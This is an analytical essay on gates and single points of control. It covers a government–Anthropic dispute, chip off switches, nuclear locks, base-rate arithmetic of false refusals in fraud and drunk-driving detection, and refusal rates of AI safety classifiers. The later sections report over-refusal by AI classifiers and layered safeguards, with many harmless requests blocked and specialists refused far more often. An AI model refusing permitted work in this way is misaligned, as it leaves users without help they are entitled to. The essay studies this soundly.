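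Each side therefore accuses the other of being a single point of control. Hegseth's original order supports Anthropic's accusation, because it required every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even in unrelated work. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later dropped that position and accepted that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other customers.

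In November the label under the 2018 law was still in force and the case still open, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

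### Off switches in AI chips

A government that can't recall a model might want to control the chips that run it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. Some researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed building checks into the chips.

The mildest proposal is a location check. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so he can't make a distant chip look close unless he extracts the key. But a slow connection can make an honestly sold chip look too far away, so the check will produce some false alarms.

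Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run only while it held a valid licence, a signed file that expires after a certain time or amount of computing. A smuggled chip would stop when its licence expired, without anyone sending a command to turn it off. A legally owned chip would also stop if the licensing office closed, lost its key or refused to renew the licence after a dispute with the owner.

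Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, objected to built-in off switches in August 2025. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such a switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s designed to let the government recover users' keys. Researchers found serious weaknesses in that chip. Reber accepted tools such as remote wiping on a phone, because the phone's owner controls them.

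Nvidia's security argument is sound. Hackers stole signing certificates from the company in 2022, and criminals then used them to make malware look legitimate. A stolen key that can stop every chip would be much worse. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make this argument. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there, and few customers want hardware that a foreign government can turn off.

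Supporters of location checks reply that most of them don't want what Reber was attacking. A chip that reports its position gives investigators a lead, and a person can then decide what to do. A false alarm leads to a phone call and doesn't shut down a data centre. They add that a published mechanism, which customers know about and outsiders can test, isn't a secret backdoor. Nvidia has partly conceded the point about location. By December 2025 it had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, though customers choose whether to install it.

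Legislators have also treated location checks and off switches differently. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law, and exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. The bill orders a study of other security mechanisms but doesn't itself require an off switch. That same month, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

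Only the second kind of proposal creates a gate. A location check gives no one new power to stop a chip, although a later law could use its reports as grounds for stopping one.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons posed the same problem much earlier. A weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because many safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use also make it harder to ensure that the weapon works when properly ordered.

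Around 1960, the United States kept many nuclear weapons at the bases of its European allies. Members of Congress who visited found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO. They keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, which higher commanders hold and send with the order to fire. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief can't try every code.

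A lock whose code is held at headquarters prevents a rogue officer or a thief from using the weapon. It also prevents a loyal officer from using it if an attack has destroyed the headquarters. An enemy who knows this has a reason to strike the headquarters first.

Planners could give copies of the code to more headquarters, some of them in aircraft, so that no single strike would destroy every copy. But someone could steal or misuse any of the extra copies. Removing the single point of failure therefore requires trusting more people with control.

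During the Cold War, American missile submarines carried no locks that needed a code from outside, because a submarine may be out of contact just when its orders matter most. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together, and added an outside code only in the 1990s. British submarines still don't need one. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter telling the commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

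Local commanders may also bypass a lock they consider dangerous. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

A chip that stops working without a fresh licence is on the "never" side of the dilemma, because it puts preventing unauthorised use ahead of staying available. That may be the right choice for a smuggled chip, but the same rule could shut down a hospital's systems if a war cut the connection to the licensing office and the licence expired.

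### What a single controller does well

A single controller can act quickly. Lutnick needed one letter to stop access to Fable on a Friday evening. If four departments had needed to agree first, the decision might have taken days, and a real attacker could have used that time.

A single point of control also makes it clear whom to blame. Lutnick signed the June letter, Kessler had to answer questions about it in Congress, and a customer knew whom to sue. When a committee shares a decision, each member can blame the others. But people can know who made a decision without knowing why. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the congressional committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

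The best argument for central control is that violators refused by one company can try another. Nine strict AI companies achieve little if a tenth will help with a biological weapon. Only someone with authority over all ten can prevent the harm, and nobody can once a company has published its model for anyone to download. People who want many independent gates have to accept that violators will look for the most lenient one.

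The argument for central control is strongest where a single missed violation would be catastrophic and the violator can choose which gatekeeper to approach. It gives little support for central control over card payments to a judge, where ten banks deciding separately would do less harm than one rule binding them all. It also depends on the centre making better decisions than the weakest member, and the centre's mistakes affect every member.

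Requiring several approvals can reduce that risk but also slows decisions. Another option is to let one person stop an operation immediately, but only for a short time. A US judge, for example, can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". Under a 14-day limit, he would have had until 26 June to justify keeping Fable offline any longer. He lifted the controls on 30 June.

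## How often refusals are wrong

All four views depend partly on how often gates make mistakes, and two people can give very different but correct figures for the same gate. A bank might decline one legitimate payment in 1,000, while half of the payments it declines are legitimate. People defending the gate tend to quote the first figure, which is a share of legitimate payments, while critics quote the second, which is a share of refusals.

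### From error rates to wrong refusals

Three quantities connect these figures: the base rate, *b*; the detection rate, *d*, which is the share of violations that the gate refuses; and the false-refusal rate, *f*, which is the share of legitimate operations that it refuses.

Suppose N operations reach the gate. Then *b*N of them are violations, and the gate correctly refuses *db*N. The other (1 − *b*)N are legitimate, and the gate wrongly refuses *f*(1 − *b*)N. Dividing the correct refusals by all refusals cancels N, so the share of refusals that are correct is

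*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With its threshold at 0.5, the bank in the earlier example refused 50 of 100 frauds and 20 of 9,900 legitimate payments, so *d* was 50% and *f* about 0.2%. Of its 70 refusals, 71% were correct. If fraud became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the bank would refuse 5 of 10 frauds and still about 20 legitimate payments. An honest customer's chance of being refused would be the same as before, but only about 20% of refusals would be correct.

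When violations are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so most refusals are correct only if *f* is smaller than *db*. If one operation in 10,000 is a violation, even a gate that catches every violation must wrongly refuse fewer than one in 10,000 legitimate operations for most of its refusals to be correct.

Real payment systems are near this limit. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, the payment company Stripe correctly allows 99.9% of legitimate payments, and about one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so *f* and *b* are both about 0.1%. About half of Stripe's refusals would be wrong if it caught every fraud, and about two-thirds if it caught half of them.

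Counting by customer gives another figure. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites industry estimates that only one in five payments declared fraudulent is actually fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year. If each customer makes 300 legitimate payments a year and each payment is equally likely to be wrongly declined, a one-in-six chance of at least one false decline means that the gate refuses about 0.06% of legitimate payments. So the same gate could be wrong in 80% of its refusals, affect 17% of customers in a year, and make a mistake on 0.06% of legitimate payments.

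### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, generating about 1,000,000 activity records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

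| Share of break-ins detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Alarms are barely less reliable if the software misses 30% of break-ins, but they become almost worthless if false alarms are 100 times as common. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such software can do, and that the rate it needs, about 1 in 100,000, might be unattainable. Overall accuracy would hide the problem, since software that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.998% of the records correctly.

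Axelsson had assumed that the site's one security officer could cope if half the alarms were false. In a longer version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he admitted that nobody had tested this for break-in alarms. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting the device well before half its alarms were false. He expected the officer to learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate.

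Nobody can ignore a gate in this way, because it refuses operations without waiting for the officer. Its false refusals burden the users instead. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events, so a gate with a false-refusal rate of 1 in 1,000 would block about 100 harmless events a day, or about four for each of two dozen users.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses, and they describe a computer site of the 1990s. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact values, because break-ins would have to become enormously more common to change it. It depends more on the assumption that the software judges each event separately. Axelsson accepted that his scenario fits less well when software looks for a stolen account. A thief who uses an account for weeks leaves traces in many events, so the software can judge the account as a whole, with much more evidence.

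### Cars that refuse drunk drivers

In 2021, the US Congress ordered NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that detects drunk or otherwise impaired drivers and prevents or limits driving. The technology has to work without the driver doing anything. The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the rule and allowed up to three more years. NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), explains why the agency hasn't issued it.

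Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver. If every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike, the detectors would stop nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips, but also about 227 million sober ones. Only about 36% of the refusals would be correct. A sober person who drives three times a day would be wrongly refused about once a year.

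| Accuracy for drunk and sober drivers | False refusals a year | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% |

NHTSA's own figure is much lower. It says 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false refusals and missed drunk drivers. It doesn't show the calculation, and an accuracy of about 99.99% would fit that range better. The agency may have meant only errors among drivers near the legal limit, where it considers current error rates unacceptably high, but then 99.9% would not be the accuracy for all trips. If 99.9% does apply to all trips, as the wording suggests, NHTSA has underestimated the number of errors, and its case for caution is stronger than it claims.

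A gate that is wrong in nearly two-thirds of its refusals could still be worth having. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes that involved a driver over the limit, and NHTSA puts the cost to society at about $165 billion. Spread over 227 million false refusals, that comes to roughly $700 each. If the gate prevented all of those deaths, it would be worthwhile as long as the average false refusal did less than $700 of harm. Being late for work probably costs less than that, but being stranded on an empty road in winter could cost much more. At 99% accuracy the limit falls to about $70, which is harder to defend. (The sum ignores injuries, and some people the car refused would find another car.)

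NHTSA knows of no technology for which anyone claims close to 99.9% accuracy. No car in production can passively detect whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Sensors that test the driver's breath or skin are still in development, and most driver-monitoring cameras are designed to detect drowsiness and inattention. The agency hasn't decided what accuracy it would require.

NHTSA describes a less ambitious gate, the ignition interlock, as proven to prevent drunk driving among people already convicted of it. These drivers have to blow into the device before the car will start. If they attempt to drive drunk more often than other people do, a larger share of the device's refusals will be correct. For example, if they were drunk on 2% of their attempted trips (an invented figure), a device that was right 99.9% of the time would be correct in about 95% of its refusals. For the whole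 population, the same device would be correct in 36% of its refusals.

### A bank's fraud alarms

Measured rates for payments are harder to find than industry estimates, but Wedge and colleagues had data from the Spanish bank BBVA. It covered about 900 million card transactions over roughly three years, with about 123,000 reports of fraudulent card use. That gives a base rate of about 0.014%, or one in 7,400. (The paper says less than 0.002%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

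The researchers built a detector that summarised each card's history with measures such as the average purchase and the usual time of day. They compared it with the bank's existing system on 1.852 million transactions it had not seen. The new detector raised 155,870 fewer false alarms, a reduction of 54%, and the share of its alarms that were correct was 91.4% higher than the old system's. If both systems caught the same number of frauds, these figures mean that about 12% of the old system's alarms were correct, compared with about 22% of the new one's.

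Nearly four in five alarms from the better system were still wrong, which is close to the industry estimate. But the researchers drew their modelling data from cards that had been used fraudulently at some point. Fraud was about 170 times as common in these data as in the bank's records as a whole, so we can't use the results to estimate how often an ordinary BBVA customer faces a false alarm. With a more typical mix of cards, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct, unless the detector raised far fewer false alarms on cards with no history of fraud.

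### Refusal rates for AI models

Published rates for AI classifiers look tiny by comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers against weapons-related requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested a later, two-stage version on real traffic.

| Classifier | Refused | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all weapons of mass destruction | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
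| Improved 2025 version, same subject | 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% more than without it | 5,000 random conversations |
| 2026 system, all weapons of mass destruction | 0.05% | One month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Paid testers attacked the prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, but it also refused almost half of ordinary traffic. A different version, which added only 0.38% to the refusal rate, blocked over 95% of automated attacks. It did not face the same human testers, so the 3,000-hour result does not apply to it.

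The 0.38% figure is also rough, because it comes from only 19 of 5,000 conversations. A true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55% could have produced the same result by chance.

Cunningham and colleagues present their 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on 0.38%. Some of the difference may arise because their figure is a share of queries and the older one is a share of conversations. If a conversation contains ten queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 0.5%. When they tested an older-style system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so by that comparison refusals fell by about a third.

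The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate can't be much more than 0.05%, but we can't tell from this figure what share of the refusals were wrong. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system catches them all, 2% of its refusals are correct. If one query in 2,500 is, 80% are correct. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either.

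Researchers also test gates on collections of prompts that look suspicious but are harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models. One collection, OR-Bench-Hard, has 1,319 prompts that its makers consider harmless. A separate classifier stopped 17.4% of these before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and Opus 5 itself declined another 6.2%. The classifier was responsible for 73.7% of the refusals, so retraining the model to be less cautious would leave most of them in place.

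These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OR-Bench-Hard collects prompts that tend to cause false refusals. On XSTest, an older collection of the same kind, the classifier stopped only 1.2% of prompts. OR-Bench-Hard's "harmless" label is also its makers' judgement, and Anthropic might defend some of the refusals.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Some researchers detect them by looking for typical opening phrases. In Jordan's tests, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two other AI models judged the replies, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase method undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with 11.5% from the judges.

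*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) shows how much a false-refusal rate can depend on the requests in the sample. It compares many safety classifiers on two sets of supposedly harmless requests: Alpaca, a set of tidy instructions, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. When set to block controversial requests as well as unsafe ones, Qwen3Guard-Gen blocked 0.43% of the Alpaca requests and 13.02% of the WildChat ones. Some of the WildChat refusals may have been correct, because real users sometimes ask for harmful things. Even so, the Alpaca figure alone would give buyers a poor idea of what to expect.

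### How a low average hides a high rate

Most people never ask an AI model about nerve agents or pathogens, so a classifier that looks for weapons has little reason to refuse them, and their harmless questions lower the average refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier that added 0.38% refusals overall added 3.4% on 1,000 real queries related to chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for AI models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

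An invented example shows how these figures fit together. Suppose specialists account for 1% of conversations and are refused in 26% of them, while everyone else is refused in 0.12% of theirs. The average refusal rate is then 0.38%. The company can truthfully report that fewer than four conversations in 1,000 include a refusal, even though specialists are refused in about one in four of theirs.

Working chemists probably don't face a rate of 26%, because few of their questions resemble a difficult exam, and 3.4% may be closer. At that rate, a chemist who asks 20 questions a day has about an even chance of being refused at least once. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the exam questions, which suggests that the classifier had trouble understanding advanced chemistry. If so, better classifiers should narrow the gap in refusal rates between specialists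 and everyone else.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 followed the same pattern. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, yet the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions. The overall rate was low mainly because few people were asking about biology or security. A security analyst who spends the day reading malicious code would have had a very different experience from the average user. To measure that difference, an operator has to count refusals separately by subject or profession. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this fairly easily for people in their verification programmes, since they already know what those people do for a living.

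Travellers are the equivalent group for card payments. In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali and Groß (2020) tested 3-D Secure 2.0, a system that banks use to check online buyers. They made purchases on two websites while varying the buyer's computer data, the amount and the region. In the card's home region, the system declined fewer than 5% of ordinary purchases, but 40% when the researchers changed one factor. From abroad, it declined about 60% with no other changes, and nearly all purchases if the computer data or the amount was also unusual. The researchers were making the payments themselves, so none of these declines stopped a thief. The experiment can't show how often real travellers are refused, but it shows that a bank with a low average refusal rate could be refusing most of a traveller's online purchases.

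### Why wrong refusals go uncounted

Complaints about card payments tend to expose mistaken approvals more readily than mistaken refusals, although Saltzer and Schroeder expected complaints to expose mistaken refusals quickly. If a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder disputes the unfamiliar charge, and the bank receives a chargeback, a demand to return the money. If the bank declines a legitimate payment, there is no charge to dispute, and the customer may simply use another card. In the bank's records, the mistaken refusal then looks the same as a prevented fraud.

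*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month trial in which a large international app used software called Daredevil to check the customer's card when a payment was flagged as suspicious. Of 12,474 flagged payments, Daredevil passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the payments it passed led to chargebacks, so at least 60% of the flagged payments were apparently legitimate. The extra check revealed thousands of apparent mistakes that the app would have made by refusing every flagged payment.

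The researchers weren't given the app's data on false positives, so anywhere from none to nearly all of the 4,862 blocked payments could have come from honest customers.

The missing outcomes also affect the other error rate. The researchers divide 12 by 7,612 and report a false negative rate of 0.16%. But that is the share of passed payments that were fraudulent, and a false negative rate should be the share of frauds that got through. If all 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent, Daredevil missed about 0.25% of the frauds. If only 12 of them were, it missed half. The trial would have produced the same chargebacks either way. (As the researchers point out, some victims may also never have reported the fraud.)

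In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat explained that a model which blocks payments changes the outcomes its makers use to judge it. If a bank declines every payment from a certain country, it will never collect examples of honest customers there, and a new model trained only on completed payments will have no evidence that such customers exist.

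Saltzer and Schroeder's expectation is more reasonable when the refused person can easily prove that the gate was wrong. The doctor left off the hospital's permission list could do so. A sober driver whose car won't start will notice the mistake, but the manufacturer may have trouble confirming that he was sober. Someone refused an answer to an innocent question about viruses knows that the refusal was a mistake, but the operator can't tell her complaint from an attacker's.

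An AI company may lack good figures for missed violations too, since it receives no chargeback when somebody misuses an answer.

### Finding out what a gate got wrong

An operator can run a gate without enforcing it, so that the gate checks every operation and records what it would have refused, but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% this way during December 2025. For payments, such a trial reveals most of the missing outcomes, because a payment that the gate would have declined goes through and either leads to a chargeback or doesn't.

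But the new gate protects nobody during the trial. The operator can keep an old gate running at the same time, but won't see the outcomes of anything the old gate refuses. The rate measured in a trial also may not last, because once refusals are real, attackers look for ways around them and honest users rephrase their questions or leave.

Manapat's solution for Stripe was to let through a random share of the payments that a gate already in use would refuse. Suppose a bank's system decides to refuse 10,000 payments a month, and the bank lets a random 5% of them, or 500, through anyway. It waits for disputes and finds that 300 were fraudulent and 200 legitimate. Because it chose the 500 at random, it can estimate that about 40% of the system's decisions to refuse, or 4,000 a month, are wrong. With a sample this size, the estimate could easily be off by about four percentage points.

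To learn this, the bank lets through 300 frauds a month, which cost it €18,000 at €60 each. It can reduce the cost by letting through one in ten borderline payments but only one in 100 of the most suspicious. In its estimates, it then counts each borderline payment it let through as ten and each highly suspicious one as 100. It learns less about the highly suspicious payments because it sees fewer of them. The bank also has to make the random choice once per card, not once per attempt. Otherwise, a thief who tried 20 times, with a 5% chance each time, would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

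Letting through a random sample of refused cases is reasonable for card fraud, where each mistake costs a known and modest sum, but it would be reckless for requests about biological weapons. Suppose a missed violation is 999 times as harmful as a false refusal, and 1% of the refused requests are real violations. Releasing 500 at random would spare 495 honest users a refusal but let five violations through, doing about ten times as much harm as good. The company might not learn which five they were, because it would receive nothing like a chargeback to identify them.

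Counting successful appeals is safer, because the gate keeps refusing requests while people appeal, but it gives only a wide range for the error rate. Suppose a gate refuses 1,000 requests, 200 people appeal, and reviewers find that 60 of them were wrongly refused. If the reviewers made no mistakes, at least 6% of the refusals were wrong. The figure would be 86% if the 800 people who didn't appeal were all wrongly refused too. Reviewers also cost money, and an operator can make its gate look better by making appeals difficult.

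Reviewing a random sample of refusals avoids that problem, because the operator chooses the cases instead of waiting for complaints. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and reviewed tens of thousands of its computer's fraud decisions, which it could compare with records of what people had earned and claimed. For an AI model, the company would need biologists or security experts to read users' private conversations. They could recognise a homework question that the classifier had wrongly flagged, but for a harder question about growing a virus they would have little more information than the classifier had, because the conversation may not show who is asking or why.

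## Whether adding checks reduces both kinds of error

An operator whose gate makes too many mistakes can add another check. A bank might run a second fraud detector alongside the first, and an AI company might put a second classifier in front of its model. Whether both kinds of error fall depends on how many checks must flag a case before the gate refuses it, and on how often the checks make the same mistake.

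### Counting votes

Plant engineers describe the voting rule as *k*-out-of-*n*. A protection system has *n* channels, each of which can call for a shutdown, and it trips when *k* of them do. In a 1-out-of-3 system any channel can stop the plant. A 2-out-of-3 system needs a majority, and a 3-out-of-3 system needs all the channels to agree. (Engineers also use the notation for the number of devices that must work to keep a process running, according to Plant Services' *Don't gamble with control safety and reliability*, so a specification has to say which it means.)

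Suppose three checks make mistakes independently, and each misses 10% of violations and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate operations. If any one of them can block an operation, the chance that a violation gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that all three allow a legitimate operation is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, so the gate wrongly refuses the other 2.97%.

Under a majority rule, a violation gets through if at least two checks miss it. Exactly two miss it 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time, and all three miss it 0.1% of the time, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation for false refusals gives about 0.03%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent.

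| Who has to object | Violations missed | Legitimate operations refused | Frauds missed | Honest payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 2.97% | 0.1 | 294 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 | 3 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 27 | 0.01 |

Only the majority rule reduces both kinds of error compared with a single check. Each of the other two rules reduces one kind and increases the other, as moving a threshold does.

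Letting any one check block a payment stops 2.7 more frauds than majority voting but turns away 291 more honest payments. Under the cost rule, this is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than about 108 times as much harm as a false refusal. For someone who puts the ratio at 999, letting any check block is the better choice despite the extra refusals.

Majority voting also reduces error only if each check is right more often than wrong. If three checks each err independently with probability *p*, the majority errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is smaller than *p* only when *p* is below one half. If each check is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

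### Silent channels and false calls

The same trade-off appears in an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, in which adding a second shutdown valve to a pipeline makes a dangerous failure less likely but a needless shutdown more likely. Either valve can stop the flow, so the protection fails only if both fail to close. But the pipeline also stops if either valve closes by mistake.

Their general result is that a *k*-out-of-*n* system for carrying out the safety function is an (*n* − *k* + 1)-out-of-*n* system for avoiding spurious trips. For the two valves, *k* is 1 and *n* is 2, so *n* − *k* + 1 is 2, and both valves have to stay open for the pipeline to keep running. With 2-out-of-3 voting, *n* − *k* + 1 is also 2, so at least two channels must work for the system to trip when needed, and at least two must be free of false signals to prevent a spurious trip.

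A *k*-out-of-*n* system can still trip if *n* − *k* channels fail silently, and it keeps running if *k* − 1 channels signal a trip by mistake. These two numbers add up to *n* − 1, so each extra channel lets the system tolerate one more failure of one kind or the other. A designer with two channels can protect against one silent failure or one false signal, but not both. Protecting against one of each takes at least three channels. With four channels, 2-out-of-4 voting tolerates two silent failures and one false signal, and 3-out-of-4 voting tolerates one silent failure and two false signals.

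### How often voting channels trip falsely

In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) introduced formulas for how many years will pass between needless shutdowns, which a plant owner can't learn from counting tolerances. They work through the formulas in their lecture slides. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which internal faults make one channel signal a trip, β (beta) the share of those faults that are common-cause failures, and *T* the average time to repair a channel.

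In a 1-out-of-2 system, a fault in either channel trips the plant, so the spurious-trip rate is

2λ.

The slides also give (2 − β)λ, which counts a shared fault once because it trips the plant only once. Lundteigen and Rausand call the equivalent result for three channels "slightly odd", since it implies that shared faults reduce spurious trips. It makes sense, though, because if every fault were shared, two channels would always trip together, and the plant would stop no more often than with one.

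For a 2-out-of-3 system the rate is

6[(1 − β)λ]²*T* + βλ.

The first term covers two separate faults that overlap. The first fault can occur in any of the three channels, at a combined rate of 3(1 − β)λ. The plant then trips if either of the other two channels gives a false call before engineers repair the first, which has a probability of about 2(1 − β)λ*T*. Multiplying the rate by this probability gives the first term. The second term, βλ, covers faults that affect all three channels at once.

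Suppose each channel, used alone, would falsely trip the plant once in ten years on average, and a repair takes a day. A 1-out-of-2 system then trips it falsely about once in five years. A 2-out-of-3 system does so about once in 6,000 years if the channels share no faults. If a tenth of the faults are shared, it does so about once in 99 years, and shared faults cause nearly all of those trips.

A later paper, *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, notes weaknesses in formulas for the spurious-trip rate and develops the formulas further. The gap between 6,000 and 99 years is too large to depend on such refinements.

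### When one cause hits several channels

With a tenth of the faults shared, 2-out-of-3 voting can't reduce spurious trips more than tenfold, because βλ is a tenth of λ whatever λ is. If the owner bought channels that were ten times as reliable, a single channel would trip falsely once in 100 years and the voting system about once in 1,000 years, which is still a tenfold improvement. Faster repairs wouldn't help much, since *T* appears only in the first term. Under the PDS method, which the Norwegian offshore industry uses, the shared term for 2-out-of-3 voting is twice as large, so the improvement is only about fivefold.

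Assuming that a tenth of failures are shared may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values for this fraction, β, from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, whereas the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The numbers varied a lot, and some installations had no shared failures for some kinds of equipment.

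Those figures describe safety equipment that failed to act, so they correspond to missed violations. The share for false trips could differ. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

Shared mistakes change the earlier example in the same way. In this version, each check's own error rates stay the same, but a tenth of its mistakes have a cause that affects all three checks.

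| Who has to object | Violations missed | Legitimate operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single check | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Two of three | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| All three | 25.6% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among the three checks still makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check. The two extreme rules lose most of their advantage. Blocking when any check objects misses about 11 times as many violations as it would if the checks' errors were independent, and blocking only when all three object produces about 1,000 times as many false refusals.

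Sometimes the cause lies outside the equipment. A flame from welding can set off every flame detector in a room, because each has detected a real flame. Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate term for such events, which doesn't change with the voting rule. For an AI company, the equivalent is a harmless question that any system would flag as dangerous.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether safeguards for language models make independent mistakes. They put seven layers around Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, any of which could block a request. To measure false refusals, they used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a layer blocked the request or the model declined it.

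| Layer or stack | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Instruction that prepares the model to refuse | 39 |
| Separate guard model | 26 |
| Probe reading a middle layer of the model | 26 |
| Vote over four altered copies of the request | 20 |
| Probe reading an early layer of the model | 15 |
| Two filters for unusual text | 8 each |
| Model with no safeguards | 8 |
| Refused by at least one layer when tested alone | 60 |
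| Prediction if the layers refused independently | 81 |
| All seven layers together | 83 |

The close match between the measured 83 and the 81 predicted by assuming independence is partly a coincidence. Each layer's figure includes the eight requests that Vicuna refuses by itself, so the prediction counts those refusals seven times. Of the 92 requests that Vicuna answers, the layers separately refuse 31, 18, 18, 12, 7, 0 and 0. Treating only these extra refusals as independent gives a prediction of about 68.

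The layers tested one at a time refused 60 different requests between them. Their separate refusals add up to 68, so they overlapped somewhat. Overlap helps because when two layers refuse the same harmless request, the user gets only one false refusal. But the complete stack refused those 60 requests and another 23 that no layer had refused alone.

Voting arithmetic can't account for the extra 23 refusals, because it applies only if each check gives the same verdict with or without the others. Two of these layers change the model's instructions or the text it reads, so together they can make it refuse something it would have answered with either layer alone. Removing the guard model hardly helped, since the remaining six layers refused 82.

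Of 400 suspicious-looking but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, at least one layer refused 90% on its own. The full stack refused 398.

The guard model alone blocked 98 out of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so the other six layers could have stopped at most two more. Adding them raised false refusals on the harmless counterparts from 26 to 83. Extra layers might help more against disguised requests, but a company would need strong evidence of that to justify refusing so many harmless requests.

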